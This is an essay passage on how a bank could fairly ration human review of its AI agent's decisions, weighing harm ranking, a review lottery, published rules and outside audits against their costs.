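George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) explains why this difference might matter. Two pilots flying near each other create similar risks for each other. A homeowner below creates no such risk for the pilots but could be hit by a falling plane. Fletcher used this imbalance to explain why the law made aircraft owners pay for damage on the ground even without proof of carelessness. Outsiders are in much the same position with an AI agent as the homeowner is with the plane.

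But customers' consent is often weak. Someone who needs a bank account accepts whatever terms the banks offer, and a job applicant rarely gets to choose how an employer screens applications. Customers can also have claims that outsiders don't. If the agent refuses a refund that the bank promised in the contract, the bank has broken a promise as well as caused a loss.

On balance, outsiders have a stronger claim than customers to protection before the agent acts, at least when their loss would be as large and as hard to reverse. Once the agent has made a mistake, both are owed a correction. A deployer could count outsiders' losses in full, favour outsiders when two cases are otherwise about equal, and require approval before an agent does something serious to them. Multiplying every outsider's loss by a fixed number would be too crude, because it could put an outsider's minor inconvenience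 ahead of a customer's rent. The deployer should also search for errors that affect outsiders, since they are the least likely to ask for a review.

### Fair rationing when people disagree

Fair-minded people could accept all of these principles and still disagree about how much weight each should have. Norman Daniels and James Sabin faced this problem in *Limits to Health Care* (1997), which asks when patients should accept an insurer's refusal to pay for a treatment. They propose four conditions for a legitimate decision:

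- **Publicity:** The organisation publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- **Relevance:** The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting everyone's needs with limited resources.
- **Appeal and revision:** People can challenge a decision, and the organisation changes its policy when new evidence or arguments warrant it.
- **Enforcement:** A regulator, or some other reliable arrangement, makes sure that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

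Meta's cross-check programme shows how having to give reasons publicly can restrain a deployer. According to the Oversight Board, internal documents showed that some employees considered the company's exemptions for listed users "not publicly defensible". If Meta had needed to publish its reasons from the start, it would have had to find better ones or drop the exemptions.

The relevance requirement rules out some reasons for making customers wait, even if a company is willing to publish them. Customers can see why a bank would first review the case of someone at risk of losing their home, but those who wait because they spend less have no reason to think that an error in their own case matters less.

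People must be able to appeal both individual decisions and the rule behind them. In May and June 2022, users couldn't appeal roughly a third of the content in Meta's cross-check programme to the Oversight Board, the outside body best placed to question it.

Daniels and Sabin's conditions don't guarantee a good rule. A company can publish respectable reasons for a mean one, and much depends on who decides what a fair-minded person would accept. Publication also makes a rule easier to game. If customers learn that mentioning rent gets them a faster review, some will mention it falsely. Das describes research showing that checking some of these statements afterwards can encourage people to be honest. The bank could check a small sample and lower the priority of anyone who clearly lied, without demanding proof from everyone in advance.

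### A rule the bank could publish

A written rule for the bank might read as follows:

1. **Guaranteed minimum.** A person reviews every case in which the law requires it, and every adverse decision that an affected person challenges. The bank staffs this work separately from its 200 daily reviews. It also draws 40 of the day's 800 cases by lot before it ranks the rest, so every case has at least a one-in-twenty chance of review.
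2. **Harm ranking.** The other 160 reviews go to the cases in which a review would prevent the most harm, using published welfare weights for each type of case. A customer's spending and the risk of a lawsuit don't count. If two cases rank equally, the bank draws lots.
3. **Time limit.** If nobody reviews a frozen wage account within two days, the bank releases enough money for a week's living costs.
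4. **Published results.** Every three months, the bank publishes the number of cases, reviews, errors and corrections for each type of case and each group of customers, along with waiting times.
5. **More reviewers.** If reviewing more cases of some type would save affected people more than it costs, the bank hires reviewers or explains publicly why it can't.

The guaranteed minimum includes the legal reviews because the bank must carry them out regardless of the harm ranking. On the example's figures, the bank should already be hiring, but without the final clause it could follow the rest of the rule and still keep its review team too small.

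Kuppler and colleagues point out that common measures of fairness suit goods that people should get because they deserve them, but not goods that should go to people in need. Equal rates of review across groups could therefore be unfair if one group faces more errors or larger losses. The bank should publish how many people got a review, how many errors remain after review, and what those errors cost.

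A group that makes up 5% of cases would get only about two lottery reviews a day, so the bank could take months to collect enough of them to detect a higher error rate in that group.

### What the lottery costs and what it buys

If the bank used all 200 reviews for frozen wage accounts (C), it would prevent $7,500 of customers' losses a day. Moving 40 of them to the lottery gives up $1,500 of that. On average, the lottery picks ten cases of each type and prevents $910 of losses, so the bank prevents $590 less a day overall, a drop of 8%. With the welfare weight of about 4.2 for C customers and no extra weight for the others, the drop is about 13%.

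On average, 10 of the 40 lottery reviews go back to C, so 30 fewer frozen accounts get a review each day. If each freeze has a 5% chance of being wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, then every four days about three wrongly frozen accounts stay frozen that reviewers would have released. A lottery with this effect needs a good justification.

Part of the justification for the lottery comes from Broome. Without it, 600 people a day have no chance of a review, however strong their cases turn out to be. A 5% chance is little comfort to someone with a wrong decision, but it gives their claim some weight. The lottery also protects people from mistakes in the ranking itself. The bank estimates that an error in a data request (B) costs a customer $50, but if the agent sends someone's new address to a violent former partner, the true loss is far greater. If the bank never reviews B, it might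 use the $50 estimate for years without discovering the mistake.

Lotteries are also hard to manipulate. A manager can't promise an important customer a review, or assure a colleague that nobody will look at an embarrassing type of case. The lottery is also a random audit, so the bank can use it to get the error rates it has to publish.

The bank could cut the lottery's net cost from $590 to $230 a day by setting the odds of review in proportion to each type's estimated chance of error. But the odds would then depend on the estimates that the lottery is supposed to test, so types of case that the bank wrongly believes safe would get fewer reviews. An equal lottery is better until the bank has enough results to trust its estimates.

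Adding staff for the lottery would be better still. Forty more reviews would cost $400 a day, which is less than the $590 that customers lose when the bank takes those reviews from C, and one reviewer could do them all. The bank could then keep all 200 reviews for C and hold the lottery among the other 600 cases, which would prevent about $710 more of customers' losses a day. Taking reviews away from people with frozen wages is defensible only while the bank can't add another reviewer. During a sudden surge, the bank could shrink the lottery for a few days, as long as it didn't stop it.

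### How an outsider could check the rule

A deployer can publish a good rule and then ignore it, or make a mistake in running a lottery. In 2011 the US State Department cancelled the results of its green card lottery after telling about 22,000 people that they had been selected. Because of a programming error, more than 90% of those selected had applied in the first two days of a month-long entry period.

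In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues describe ways to prove that an organisation made a random choice properly without publishing everyone's data. The bank could adapt them in a few steps:

1. It lists the day's cases by number and publishes a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list.
2. An outside body then publishes a random number that nobody could have predicted.
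3. A published formula uses that number to pick 40 cases.
4. An auditor with access to the list repeats the calculation and checks that reviewers examined those 40.

The bank could still cheat by leaving awkward cases off the list. To prevent this, it could give each customer a case number when the agent makes a decision, and let them check that the number is on the list. Outsiders wouldn't have a number, so the auditor would also need to compare the list with the agent's log of its actions.

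Checking the harm ranking takes less technology. The auditor can recalculate the scores for a random sample of the ranked reviews. If the bank had secretly given one in ten of those reviews to favoured customers, a sample of 29 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor should also recalculate the scores of some unreviewed cases, in case the bank lowered them to keep people out of the queue.

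None of this shows that the reviewers did their job. To test that, the auditor needs to plant errors with the regulator's permission and without the bank's knowledge. Some errors should affect customers who spend a lot and others should affect customers who spend very little, with equal potential harm in both groups. If the bank follows its rule, its reviewers should find and correct both kinds at about the same rate.
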